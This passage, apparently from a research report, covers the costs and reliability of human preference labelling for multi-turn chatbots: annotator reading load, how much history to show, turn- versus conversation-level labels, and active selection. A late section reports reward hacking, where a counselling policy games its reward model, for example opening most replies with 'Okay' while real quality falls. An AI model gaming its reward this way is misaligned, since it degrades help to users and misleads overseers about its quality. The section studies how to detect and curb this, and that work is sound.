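A new annotator also has to read the earlier conversation. Each finished turn adds one message and one chosen reply, or about 265 tokens. Someone who judges turn k therefore reads 265(k − 1) tokens of history as well as the 500 for the current turn. If a different person judges every turn, the total is

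500n + 265 × n(n − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the conversation's length, because each new annotator rereads everything that came before.

To turn tokens into wages, we need a reading speed. He and colleagues' annotators took about 57 seconds to judge a helpfulness pair. In the dataset they used, the average conversation and its two candidate replies come to about 340 tokens, which suggests a rate of roughly 350 tokens a minute, including the time to decide. At $20 an hour, the costs are:

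| Turns | Tokens, same annotator throughout | Tokens, new annotator at each turn | Wages, same annotator | Wages, new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 3,600 | $1.90 | $3.40 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 16,900 | $4.80 | $16 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 60,400 | $9.50 | $58 |

The wage figures don't include time spent writing messages and waiting for replies. The token counts for a single annotator are also minimums, because people forget things and scroll back to check. New annotators who skim may read fewer tokens than the table lists. The reading speed is the least certain figure, because length only partly explains how long a comparison takes.

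The history also makes up much of the reading in Meta's own data. The average training example has about 800 tokens but includes only one of the two replies. A new annotator would have to read both, or about 1,030 tokens, which is twice as much as the person holding the conversation reads.

This gap widened during the project. In the first weekly batch, a new annotator would have read about 710 tokens per comparison, and the person holding the conversation about 340. In the last batch, the figures were about 1,270 and 550. Longer replies explain more of this growth than extra turns do, because the average number of turns hardly changed during the project. Meta's engineers, however, attributed the growth in their examples to a deliberate effort to collect more conversations with several turns.

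The amount of reading grows with the square of a conversation's length only when the developer gives different turns to different people. One outside annotator who judges all ten turns in order reads about 5,000 tokens, the same as the person who held the conversation.

There are still good reasons to bring in a new annotator, such as getting a second opinion on a difficult choice or having a specialist check a medical answer. A second opinion on the tenth turn alone requires reading about 2,900 tokens, almost six times as many as on the first turn. If a developer wants to measure agreement, it is cheaper to have the second annotator label whole conversations than late turns from many different conversations. NVIDIA's practice of labelling only the last reply is also expensive because the annotator has to read the earlier turns to produce a single label.

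### Evidence that length adds work

The best evidence that people avoid long conversations when they have to label every turn comes from *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotional intelligence in chatbots. It collected 200 conversations between 11 paid participants and language models on subjects such as money, family and work. Participants had to complete at least five turns per conversation and could continue as long as they liked, but only 38 conversations went beyond six turns, and the longest had 11. The researchers attributed this to the work of labelling each turn.

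That work was far more demanding than choosing between two replies. For each turn, participants answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the model's reply, once for what it did and once for what they would have preferred. They then wrote their own ideal reply and compared three versions in pairs, giving four answers for each pair. Each turn therefore required at least 32 answers and a written reply. The researchers expected each conversation to take between 30 and 90 minutes.

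Participants may also have stopped early because of how they were paid. They earned $20 an hour plus $50 for every ten accepted conversations, or $5 per conversation regardless of length. Pay for a 30-minute conversation therefore worked out at $30 an hour, and for a 90-minute one at about $23. Lubrano and colleagues had no comparison group with less labelling to do. Anthropic's annotators made only one choice per turn and their conversations were also short, so many conversations may end early because people have finished what they wanted to discuss.

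Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Huawei directly measured the effect of shortening the text. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues*, they asked annotators to list what a customer wanted, such as a red item costing less than $50. This is difficult in a long conversation because customers add, change and withdraw requests. Their alternative format, IterChat, replaces the earlier conversation with a list of the customer's known preferences and shows only the latest exchange in full.

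Four annotators each labelled 288 items in both formats. With the full conversations, they took an average of 4.08 hours (51 seconds per item) and got 73% of the items exactly right. With the shorter format, they took 2.92 hours (about 37 seconds per item) and got 84% right.

These results probably overstate how much a similar format would help with preference comparisons. An item counted as correct only if the annotator got the whole list right, so forgetting one detail from an early turn made the answer wrong. In a choice between two replies, a forgotten detail matters only if it affects which reply is better. The times also leave out the work of listing the known preferences. Wang and colleagues generated the data from such lists, but a developer with real conversations would have to write the lists, or have a model write them, and then check them.

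### Whether labels get worse at later turns

Bai and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted annotators' choices at each turn of a conversation, using a large set of held-out comparisons. Accuracy was somewhat higher on the first exchange than on later ones, but nearly constant after that. If annotators made more mistakes as conversations went on, accuracy should have kept falling.

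This is good evidence against a steady decline, although accuracy can stay level for other reasons. If the two replies differed more at later turns, the choices would be easier to predict, which could hide an increase in careless mistakes. Annotators could also abandon conversations that bored or confused them, so the conversations that reached a late turn are a selected group. The annotators had held the conversations themselves, so the result does not show how well a new annotator would judge the tenth turn.

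Human agreement gives a more direct check. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 pairs of questions in which the second builds on the first. In one pair, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models.

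| Agreement between two people | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a tie as a separate answer | 63% | 67% |
| Leaving out ties | 81% | 82% |

Agreement rose from 63% at the first turn to 67% at the second, but the difference could be chance, since each figure comes from only about 700 votes.

However, the second question may also have made the models easier to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred the stronger commercial models, such as Claude and GPT-3.5, more often at the second turn than at the first. A clearer difference in quality could have offset the difficulty of the extra reading. The comparison also differs from Anthropic's protocol because each model continued from its own first answer, so the annotators compared replies with two different histories. Two turns are also too few to show what happens after ten turns.

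In the emotional-intelligence study, Lubrano and colleagues had 11 language models predict how participants would describe the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether a reply gave advice before asking any questions. The models' average accuracy fell slightly, from 86.6% in the first third of a conversation to 83.2% in the last third. The researchers suggest that the subject had drifted or the situation had become more ambiguous. But participants labelled the turns in order after a long conversation, so they were also more tired by the end, and the models may have had more trouble with the longer text. The models' overall scores did not differ clearly between short and long conversations.

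### What happens when annotators see less of the history

Showing annotators only the last few messages would save reading time. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested this in *Context Does Matter*, using 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowdworkers rated a single recommendation after seeing none, three or seven of the earlier messages. Some judged whether it was relevant to the request. Others judged how useful it was, and could also see what the user wrote next.

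Three people rated each recommendation. The table shows their agreement on the kappa scale introduced earlier:

| What annotators saw besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary written by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
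| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Annotators agreed more about whether recommendations were relevant when they saw more of the conversation history. Without it, they tended to give recommendations the benefit of the doubt and rated more of them as relevant. Hiding the history therefore makes labels too generous as well as less consistent. In a preference comparison, annotators without the history would likewise find both replies acceptable and have to choose on style.

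By contrast, annotators agreed most about usefulness when they saw three earlier messages and least when they saw seven. Siro and colleagues attribute this partly to cases where the history and the user's next message suggested different labels. For example, the system might recommend a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might then say they would watch it. An annotator who saw only the end of the conversation would call the recommendation useful, but one who had read all of it could reasonably label it useful or not useful.

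Changing the amount of history also changed the ratings. Relevance labels made with no history matched those made with seven messages in 61% of cases. Usefulness labels matched in only 15% of cases, whereas random answers on a three-point scale would match in about 33% if every answer were equally common. The extra history must have shifted the ratings in a consistent direction, so a developer cannot safely combine labels from annotators who saw different amounts of text.

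Agreement on both questions was highest when annotators saw the user's first request, copied word for word. GPT-4's summary led to less agreement, even though it contained more information. The researchers had to replace 15 summaries that left out more than a third of the films mentioned, and annotators complained that summaries did not convey how the user felt. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models should write more accurate summaries.

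The first request worked so well partly because people in this dataset usually wanted the same kind of film throughout. It would fail if the user changed their mind halfway, and Siro and colleagues recommend a model-written description for such conversations. In the nut allergy example, a copy of the first message would be enough, unless the user didn't mention the allergy until the third message.

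High agreement also does not prove that the labels were right. Annotators who see only the first request may agree because they have all missed the same later correction. Annotators who saw the GPT-4 summary agreed with each other less about usefulness than those who saw the first request, but their labels matched those from the other conditions more often. The study used only 40 conversations, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The researchers argue that shorter histories reduce effort, but they give no timings.

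The conversations were also much shorter than those with a modern assistant, with 10 or 11 messages of about 14 words each. A whole conversation was about 150 words, less than an average reply from Llama 2, so people could easily read all of it. Annotators might skim or miss things in a history of several thousand words, and a good summary could help them more than it did here.

### Telling extra time from extra error

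The time a comparison takes depends mostly on how much of the text is new to the annotator, while accuracy depends on whether the annotator remembers the facts that decide which response is better. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy early in a twenty-message conversation, and one of the responses being compared might suggest an almond cake. An annotator who reads all twenty messages and notices the allergy takes longer but makes no more mistakes, while one who sees only the last message works quickly and may choose the almond cake.

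A developer can measure the two effects separately by giving several groups of annotators the same pairs of replies with different amounts of history, then recording how long each group takes and how often its choices match those of people who studied the whole conversation. If the full history takes longer to read but the choices are no worse, the developer only has to pay for more time. If the choices get worse, annotators may be missing important details, and a short list of facts from earlier in the conversation could help. Of the studies above, only the one by Wang and colleagues measured both time and accuracy, and its annotators were not choosing between replies.

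The formulas for reading load and label information allow a rough comparison of what each effect would cost. Suppose annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs at the first turn, as they did for InstructGPT, but on only 68% at the tenth. The information in each label would fall from 0.36 bits to 0.28, so the developer would need about 30% more labels to compensate. An annotator who joins at the tenth turn has to read almost six times as much as one who judges the first, which would raise the cost of each label by far more than 30%. Unless label quality falls much more sharply than this, a developer saves most by having one person label the whole conversation.

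That saving does not help when annotators have read everything and still disagree about what the question means. In the film study, people who knew the whole conversation could reasonably give a repeated recommendation either rating, depending on whether they judged it by the earlier messages or by the user's reaction. Clearer instructions about what to judge might settle this, but more reading time would not.

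## Judging one reply or the whole conversation

In a turn-level comparison, annotators choose between two candidate replies at one point in a conversation. In a conversation-level comparison, they read two whole conversations and choose the better one. Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA all collected turn-level comparisons, which take less reading and show which reply the annotator preferred.

In turn-level comparisons, annotators can prefer a reply that harms the conversation. Suppose a user asks when the football season starts. One reply confidently gives the date for American football, and the other asks which sport the user means. An annotator who sees only these two replies may prefer the first because it looks complete, although it is useless to a soccer fan. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that such labels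 are one reason chat models guess what users mean instead of asking. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a seller who asks for a very high price, which can look like a mistake at the time but be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale.

### How one better turn gets lost

A conversation-level comparison accounts for the outcome, but the label does not show which turn caused it. A simple, purely illustrative model gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

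Two conversations, A and B, have n turns each. At one turn, A's reply is better than B's by exactly σ. At every other turn, the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so sometimes A is ahead and sometimes B. The annotator adds up the quality of all the turns without error and picks the conversation with the higher total. The other n − 1 turns add a random difference with a standard deviation of σ√(2(n − 1)), so A wins with probability

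Φ(1 / √(2(n − 1))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z.

| Turns in each conversation | How often A wins | Comparisons needed to detect A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 27 |
| 5 | 64% | 100 |
| 10 | 59% | 220 |
| 20 | 56% | 470 |

The last column gives the number of comparisons needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Ten-turn conversations need about eight times as many comparisons as two-turn ones. They also take five times as long to read, so reaching the same finding costs about forty times as much.

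A turn-level comparison removes the noise from the other turns, because the annotator looks only at the two replies being compared. Annotators who pick the better reply about three times in four, the rate estimated earlier for Anthropic, would do about as well as in the top row of the table, however long the conversation was.

Assuming that turns are independent, however, favours turn-level comparisons. Suppose A's better reply comes in the first turn and also raises the quality of each of its later replies by a third of σ, as a well-chosen question might. In a comparison of ten-turn conversations, A then wins 83% of the time instead of 59%. Three-quarters of the benefit comes after the first turn, so an annotator who compares only the first two replies misses it. Turn-level labels should therefore work well when a user asks a series of separate questions, and less well in tutoring, negotiation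 or counselling, where one reply affects much of what follows.

### What an annotator is judging in mid-conversation

Annotators can also choose a reply based on where they guess it will lead. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) studied what people might be judging when they compare two fragments of a longer sequence. In one of their examples, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid, and every step carries a small penalty. One fragment is short and ends at the left edge of the grid, while the other has twice the total penalty but leaves the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who counts only the penalties so far would choose the short fragment, but most people would probably choose the one that ends closer to the treasure. Someone who believes that the robot can leave by the left edge and reappear on the right would prefer the short one.

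Marklund and Van Roy compare three accounts of how people score a fragment:

| Account | What the person scores |
|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards within the fragment |
| Cumulative advantage | How each action compares with the best one available at the time |
| Bootstrapped return | The rewards within the fragment, plus the rewards the person expects to follow |

In symbols, the bootstrapped return is

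r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + V(final state),

where each r is the reward for one step and V is the person's estimate of what the final state is worth. The two scores then go into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a chat assistant, r would be how good a reply is in itself, and V how promising the conversation looks after it.

The accounts lead to different conclusions when people have mistaken beliefs. Suppose someone wrongly thinks that the left edge is a shortcut and keeps choosing fragments that end there. A learner that uses cumulative advantage assumes that the person understands the grid, so it infers that they want the robot at the left edge. A learner that estimates r and V separately can attribute the choices to a mistaken V and still find the right goal. Marklund and Van Roy proved that this works for a broad class of preferences, given enough choices. It also works if people ignore the future,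 since V is then zero everywhere. A learner that assumes people ignore the future has no such guarantee when they do look ahead.

Separating the two quantities takes a lot of data. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two artificial people both wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through walls. From about 15,000 choices, the learner recovered nearly the same rewards for both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the expected future counted for more in the choices, and faster when both fragments ended on the same square, because V was then equal for both fragments and cancelled out.

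Most reward models for chat give each reply a single score, which mixes r and V. If annotators believe that users dislike clarifying questions, the reward model learns to give those questions lower scores, whether or not the belief is true. The shortcut of using fragments that end in the same state is hard to apply to chat, because different replies leave the conversation in different states.

Developers can tell annotators how far ahead to look. In a study of chatbots at Facebook, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked people "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" To answer, an annotator has to judge the reply and also guess how the conversation will continue, so the quality of the label depends on the quality of that guess.

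### Showing annotators what happened next

Annotators don't have to guess if they can see how the conversation continued. In Zhang and colleagues' proposed method, an annotator who receives a clarifying question answers it and reads the model's next reply before choosing. They call the result a double-turn preference. Several annotators with different intentions label each prompt, and the reply that satisfies the most people is preferred. Ties between a direct answer and a question go to the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

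The researchers tested the method with simulated annotators, using questions people had typed into Google that human annotators had found to have more than one acceptable answer. Each simulated annotator wanted one of those answers and preferred whichever reply led to it. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had F1 scores 4–5% higher when trained on double-turn preferences than on ordinary turn-level ones. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the wanted answers it gives. In a related test, the method made models 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. The simulation didn't account for users losing patience with questions, so the gain with real users could be smaller. Human annotators would also need an extra exchange for every clarifying question among the replies they compared.

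A small study at Amazon suggests that people can judge single replies very consistently when they know what followed. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) had eight people use the Alexa voice assistant to achieve 30 set goals. For half of the goals, users rated each response from 1 to 5. For the other half, they rated the whole interaction so far after each turn. Six annotators then rated the same conversations, three for each type of rating. The correlations below run from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

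| | Single response | Interaction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Turns rated | 950 | 700 |
| Correlation between annotators | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with users' own ratings | 0.76 | 0.32 |

*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports slightly higher figures of 0.26 and 0.36 for the interaction so far. It also notes that a running rating makes it hard to tell which turn went wrong, because each rating depends on the turns before it.

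The annotators who rated single responses could see the full conversation and were instructed to take the user's later reaction into account. If the user repeated a request in different words, for example, the response had probably failed. The high agreement is therefore evidence that annotators can rate a response consistently with hindsight, but weak evidence that they can do so before seeing the user's reaction.

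Agreement on the interaction so far was also low because annotators were supposed to start afresh whenever the user turned to an unrelated goal, and they hardly agreed on where that happened (a kappa of 0.16). Users moved between music, calendars and weather within one session. Choosing between two finished conversations on the same subject would avoid this problem. The 0.94 is probably high, since three novice annotators who rated single responses in another set of conversations reached only 0.75.

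### Training on the outcome of a conversation

Lang and colleagues, at Google, used conversation-level labels to train a policy without anyone having to say which turn mattered. Their method works in four steps:

1. The policy holds two conversations on the same topic with a simulated partner.
2. A preference model, trained beforehand on labelled pairs of conversations, estimates the probability that one is better than the other.
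3. A value model learns to predict, at each turn, how likely the conversation is to turn out better than a rival one.
4. Training makes a reply more likely if it led to a better result than the value model had predicted, and less likely if it led to a worse one.

A question from the policy that looks weak at the time can therefore receive credit for the good ending it leads to. One pair of conversations gives little information about any single turn, but the value model is trained on thousands of pairs. The computer, rather than the annotator, traces an outcome back to its causes. The comparisons must still contain enough information for this, so the noise in the simple model above remains.

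The researchers tried two versions. One is a multi-turn form of ordinary RLHF, in which a reward model gives each finished conversation a single score. The other, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), compares the policy's conversations with each other instead of scoring them, and aims for a policy that no other policy would beat more than half the time. The researchers proved that both versions reach their targets in a simplified setting with a limited number of possible states.

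In the main experiment, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student who learned best in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on activities. The teacher had to find out which way. Google's Gemini Ultra chose the better of two lessons using written criteria. The comparison policy learned from turn-level labels, for which the labelling model chose between two replies by considering their effect on the whole conversation. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred lessons by the policies trained on conversation-level labels to lessons by the comparison policy.

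| Trained on conversation-level labels | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| Best version of MTPO | 72% | More than 93% |

The first row is the fairer test of the labels, because both policies used the same kind of reward model. The second row also includes the benefit of a different training method.

Lang and colleagues also tried turn-level labels with hindsight. They continued the conversation to the end from each of the two replies and chose the reply that led to the better lesson. In comparisons scored by a smaller judge model, multi-turn RLHF still won 59% of the time against a policy trained on these labels. One explanation they offer is that the labels depend on how the original policy would have continued the conversation, so they become misleading as training changes the policy. The double-turn method could have the same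 weakness, although it looks only one exchange ahead.

In a second experiment, the policy played a car dealer, and the conversation with the higher sale price was usually labeled the better one. MTPO learned only from these comparisons and reached an average reward of 58.6. A policy that received the actual prices reached 58.4, and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Comparisons worked about as well as prices here, but a program had calculated the labels from the prices, so they contained no human misreadings or differences in taste.

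Gemini Ultra both judged the results and wrote the lessons that the teacher and student learned from, so neither experiment used human labels. The experiments show that training can use conversation-level labels when they are plentiful and consistent, but human annotators may not be able to supply such labels at a reasonable price.

### How well people can supply each kind of label

*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), the largest human dataset with labels at both levels, suggests that turn-level labels are more useful for training. It contains 32,459 preference annotations on conversations that combine text and images. Thirty full-time annotators judged individual turns on four qualities, such as whether the text matched the images, and whole conversations on five, such as whether the assistant kept track of the context. When the researchers trained models to predict the annotators'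 choices, the models generally learned more effectively from turn-level preferences. Models trained directly on conversation-level preferences often missed finer distinctions.

One advantage of conversation-level preferences was that a model trained on them predicted turn-level choices better than a model trained on turn-level preferences predicted conversation-level ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that overall preferences are more stable, while the preference at a given turn depends more on the moment. They also saw conversations in which each reply scored well but the assistant drifted from what the user wanted and left out important steps. Training on turn-level labels would reward every reply in such a conversation.

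The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict Google's. Chen and colleagues measured how well a model could predict human labels, while Lang and colleagues measured how good the trained policy was. Turn-level labels can be easier to predict and still leave out something the policy needs to learn. The conversations also differed. AI models wrote both sides of the image conversations, and each conversation started from a single question, so a good reply at one turn was likely to be good for the whole conversation. The lessons depended on finding out early how the student liked to learn.

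Smith and colleagues compared judging single replies with judging whole conversations. Crowdworkers chatted with bots for six turns. In one version they chose between replies from two different bots at every turn, and in another they chose between two finished conversations. Turn-level choices worked well when one bot's replies clearly suited the context better, while conversation-level choices worked better when the difference took several turns to appear or was an overall pattern, such as average reply length. The researchers wanted to rank finished bots, which takes far fewer labels than training a reward model, but the same differences between the methods would matter in training.

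Smith and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people give extra weight to what they read first and last. If this applies to conversations, a label for a whole conversation may reflect its opening and ending more than the turns in between.

Some researchers shorten long conversations because they are hard to compare. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare a human tutor with an AI tutor on school mathematics problems. The human tutor's conversations averaged about 10 turns, and the AI tutor's ran from 5 to 60. In early tests, people took much longer to compare long conversations because they kept going back and forth between the two texts. The researchers cut every conversation to its first five turns, choosing five as the lower limit of average human working memory.

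Even then, 30 pairs took 45 to 60 minutes. Annotators judged each pair on four qualities, so each choice took 22 to 30 seconds on average. Agreement among the five annotators for each pair was low, which the researchers attributed to the complexity of the task. Qualities such as empathy are also partly a matter of taste.

Cutting the conversations saved time, but it meant that annotators judged only the openings and didn't see whether the student solved the problem. This seems to have affected the ratings for conciseness. The AI tutor's conversations were longer in 135 cases and shorter in 68, yet annotators rated the AI tutor as more concise. When the human tutor's conversation was shorter, they picked it as more concise only 40% of the time. They had seen only five turns of each conversation, so they could not tell how long the lessons went on and were probably judging how briefly the tutors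 wrote.

### What reward models miss when only the last reply differs

In a standard turn-level dataset, the two texts in each pair are identical until the final reply. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model trained on such pairs learns too little about faults that span several turns, such as contradictions. They considered it prohibitively expensive to have people compare long conversations, so they generated pairs in which one conversation was deliberately made worse.

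They took the beginning of an existing conversation and had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the good version, the assistant answered normally. In the bad version, it rewrote each user message as a related but different request and answered that one. The finished text left out the rewritten request, so each original message was followed by a well-written answer to the wrong question. After several turns, the two conversations differed throughout.

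The researchers added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They then used it to choose the best of two, four or eight replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting conversations better than those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs, and the gap generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. Accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

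This supports the argument but does not settle it. The same Gemini model created the extra pairs and judged the results, so the new reward model may have just learned to match Gemini's judgments. The ordinary reward model's training data was also less varied, and the researchers did not test whether 31,000 more ordinary pairs would have helped as much. Answering the wrong question is also a fairly obvious fault, and a reward model that learns to detect it may still not detect that a tutor never lets the student think.

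A model's skill at single replies only partly carries over to conversations. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) placed related questions and answers before standard test prompts, making conversations of up to eight user turns. The final prompt made sense by itself, so a model didn't need the earlier turns to answer it well. GPT-4.1 compared each model's reply in the conversation with the same model's reply to the prompt alone. A result below 50% means that the conversation made the model's replies worse.

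| Model | How often the reply in conversation won |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |

Nine of the ten models tested fell below 50%. All of them are at least several months old, and newer ones may do better. Reply length may also explain part of the gap, since models might write shorter replies late in a conversation and AI judges often favour long ones. The losses were smaller in a second test, which adjusted for length and compared each model with GPT-4. GPT-5 Chat won 88.5% of comparisons on single prompts and 83.5% in conversations, and GPT-5.2 won 83.5% and 82.1%.

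Adding conversations to the training data reduced the gap. When Graf and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on preferences for single prompts only, its replies in conversation won 35.0% of the time. Adding 10,000 machine-written conversations, less than 5% of the preference data, raised this to 41.2%, and 20,000 raised it to 44.2%. Scores on single prompts hardly changed. A developer who has mostly single-turn labels may need only a modest number of conversations to recover much of the loss. The test does not cover cases where the model must remember something from an earlier turn, such as a nut allergy, so it probably understates how much conversation data can help.

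### Policies that game the reward model over several turns

Training on whole conversations might also stop a policy from exploiting the reward model. If a policy learns to begin every reply with the same word, a reward model that is given the earlier replies could detect the repetition and lower the score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on an AI counsellor, using a reward model trained on the judgements of clinical psychologists.

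The policy was first trained on single replies. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

They then let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the policy's reward was the average of these scores. MindEval results again improved at first and then declined while the reward model's score kept rising. The policy also showed some of the same habits, such as putting several questions in one reply.

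However, the average of four turn-level scores is still a turn-level judgement. Nobody had compared whole counselling sessions, so the reward model had no direct information about which sessions went well. The training method also gave every reply in a conversation the same credit, whereas Google's value model could distinguish helpful turns from harmful ones. The experiment shows that longer conversations do not fix a reward model's faults, but a reward model trained on conversation-level labels might have behaved differently.

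Adding a second language model to look for bad habits during training did help. Every five steps, it read 32 of the policy's recent conversations and could add one new penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to score highly. A third model checked each reply and subtracted half a point for every penalty that applied. With this system, MindEval scores stayed high in the multi-turn runs. In the single-reply runs, they peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80.

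More labels against the known habits did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs in which only the rejected reply had the habits, and added them to roughly 30,000 original training samples. The retrained reward model's accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy on it, MindEval results again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new.

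## Getting more training signal from each human label

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can try to learn more from each annotator's time in two ways. One is to choose which pairs of replies annotators compare, which researchers call active selection. The other is to ask annotators for more than a single choice once they have read the replies.

### Four ways to collect choices

The largest reported gain from active selection comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. They compared four ways of collecting choices:

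| Method | Who writes the replies | When training happens | Which pair the annotator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after the last choice | A random pair |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 choices | From scratch after each round | A random pair |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 choices | Two of 16 replies, at random |
| Uncertainty-guided | The current policy | After every 64 choices | The pair with the most uncertain outcome |

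Meta used periodic collection for Llama 2, gathering labels in weekly batches. Shorter rounds give better results because the data is closer to on-policy, but each round requires training the models again. Online collection avoids this retraining by slightly adjusting the existing models after each batch.

### How the system chooses a pair

The uncertainty-guided method repeats five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 replies to each of 64 new prompts. Sixteen replies make 120 possible pairs.
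2. For every pair, 100 versions of the reward model each predict the probability that a person will prefer one reply to the other.
3. For each prompt, the annotator receives the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.
4. The 64 choices update the reward model and its 100 versions.
5. The updated reward model trains the policy, which then writes replies to the next 64 prompts.

The 100 versions share almost all of the reward model. Each adds only two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the choices, and all these networks together add less than 5% to the number of parameters. The random weights make the versions' predictions differ at first. Training brings the predictions together for the kinds of replies that people have already compared, so the remaining differences show where the reward model lacks data.

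In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral", so choosing between them would show which answer people consider right.

The policy trains partly on different pairs from the ones annotators see. For each prompt, the system also takes the highest- and lowest-scoring replies and trains the policy to prefer the higher-scoring one. It then does the same with 64 more prompts that no annotator has seen, so each batch of 64 human choices supports training on 128 prompts.

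### The small term that prevents collapse

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, ε, to the training signal for each reply:

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε.

A positive signal makes reply Y more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair enters training in both orders. If the reward model gives Y a 70% chance of winning, the signals without ε are +0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

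The two signals no longer cancel, so overall, training makes the policy's own replies slightly more likely. This probably helps because making a poor reply less likely makes other text more likely, and that text may be even worse and may never have been scored by the reward model. Training more slowly or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but both gave worse results.

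The system also penalises the policy for diverging from a moving average of its own recent versions, whereas the methods described earlier penalise divergence from the starting point. This slows the policy's changes without limiting how far it can eventually move.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

The uncertainty-guided method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results the offline method got with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues measured this by how often the trained policy's replies to 1,000 new prompts beat the starting model's. Needing fewer labels would cut wages from $64,000 to $6,400 at 32 cents a label, or from $466,000 to about $47,000 at $2.33.

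The tenfold figure compares the complete system with offline collection, so it combines the benefits of newer replies, frequent updates and better-chosen pairs. A developer that already collects labels in rounds should expect a smaller saving. A flat learning curve also makes savings look large. If ten times as many offline labels would raise the win rate by only a few points, any method that is a few points better counts as saving 90% of the labels.

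The thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. The researchers had 200,000 training prompts and fitted this curve to the win rates:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Extending the curves suggests that a million uncertainty-guided choices would match a billion offline ones.

Under this formula, the equivalent number of offline choices grows as a power of n. For 20,000 choices to match 200,000 offline choices and a million to match a billion, the power has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison, which no experiment of this size can confirm.

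Even the tenfold gain has yet to be shown with human annotators. The choices came from a simulated annotator, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. Its random errors followed exactly the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and it had a single, consistent set of preferences. The same reward model was also used to calculate the final win rates, so a policy that had learned to exploit its faults would have appeared to improve.

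The method chose among replies but took prompts in random order. Choosing prompts as well might save more labels. Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, for which they suggest adding a model that predicts how a conversation will go, as Marklund and Van Roy proposed.

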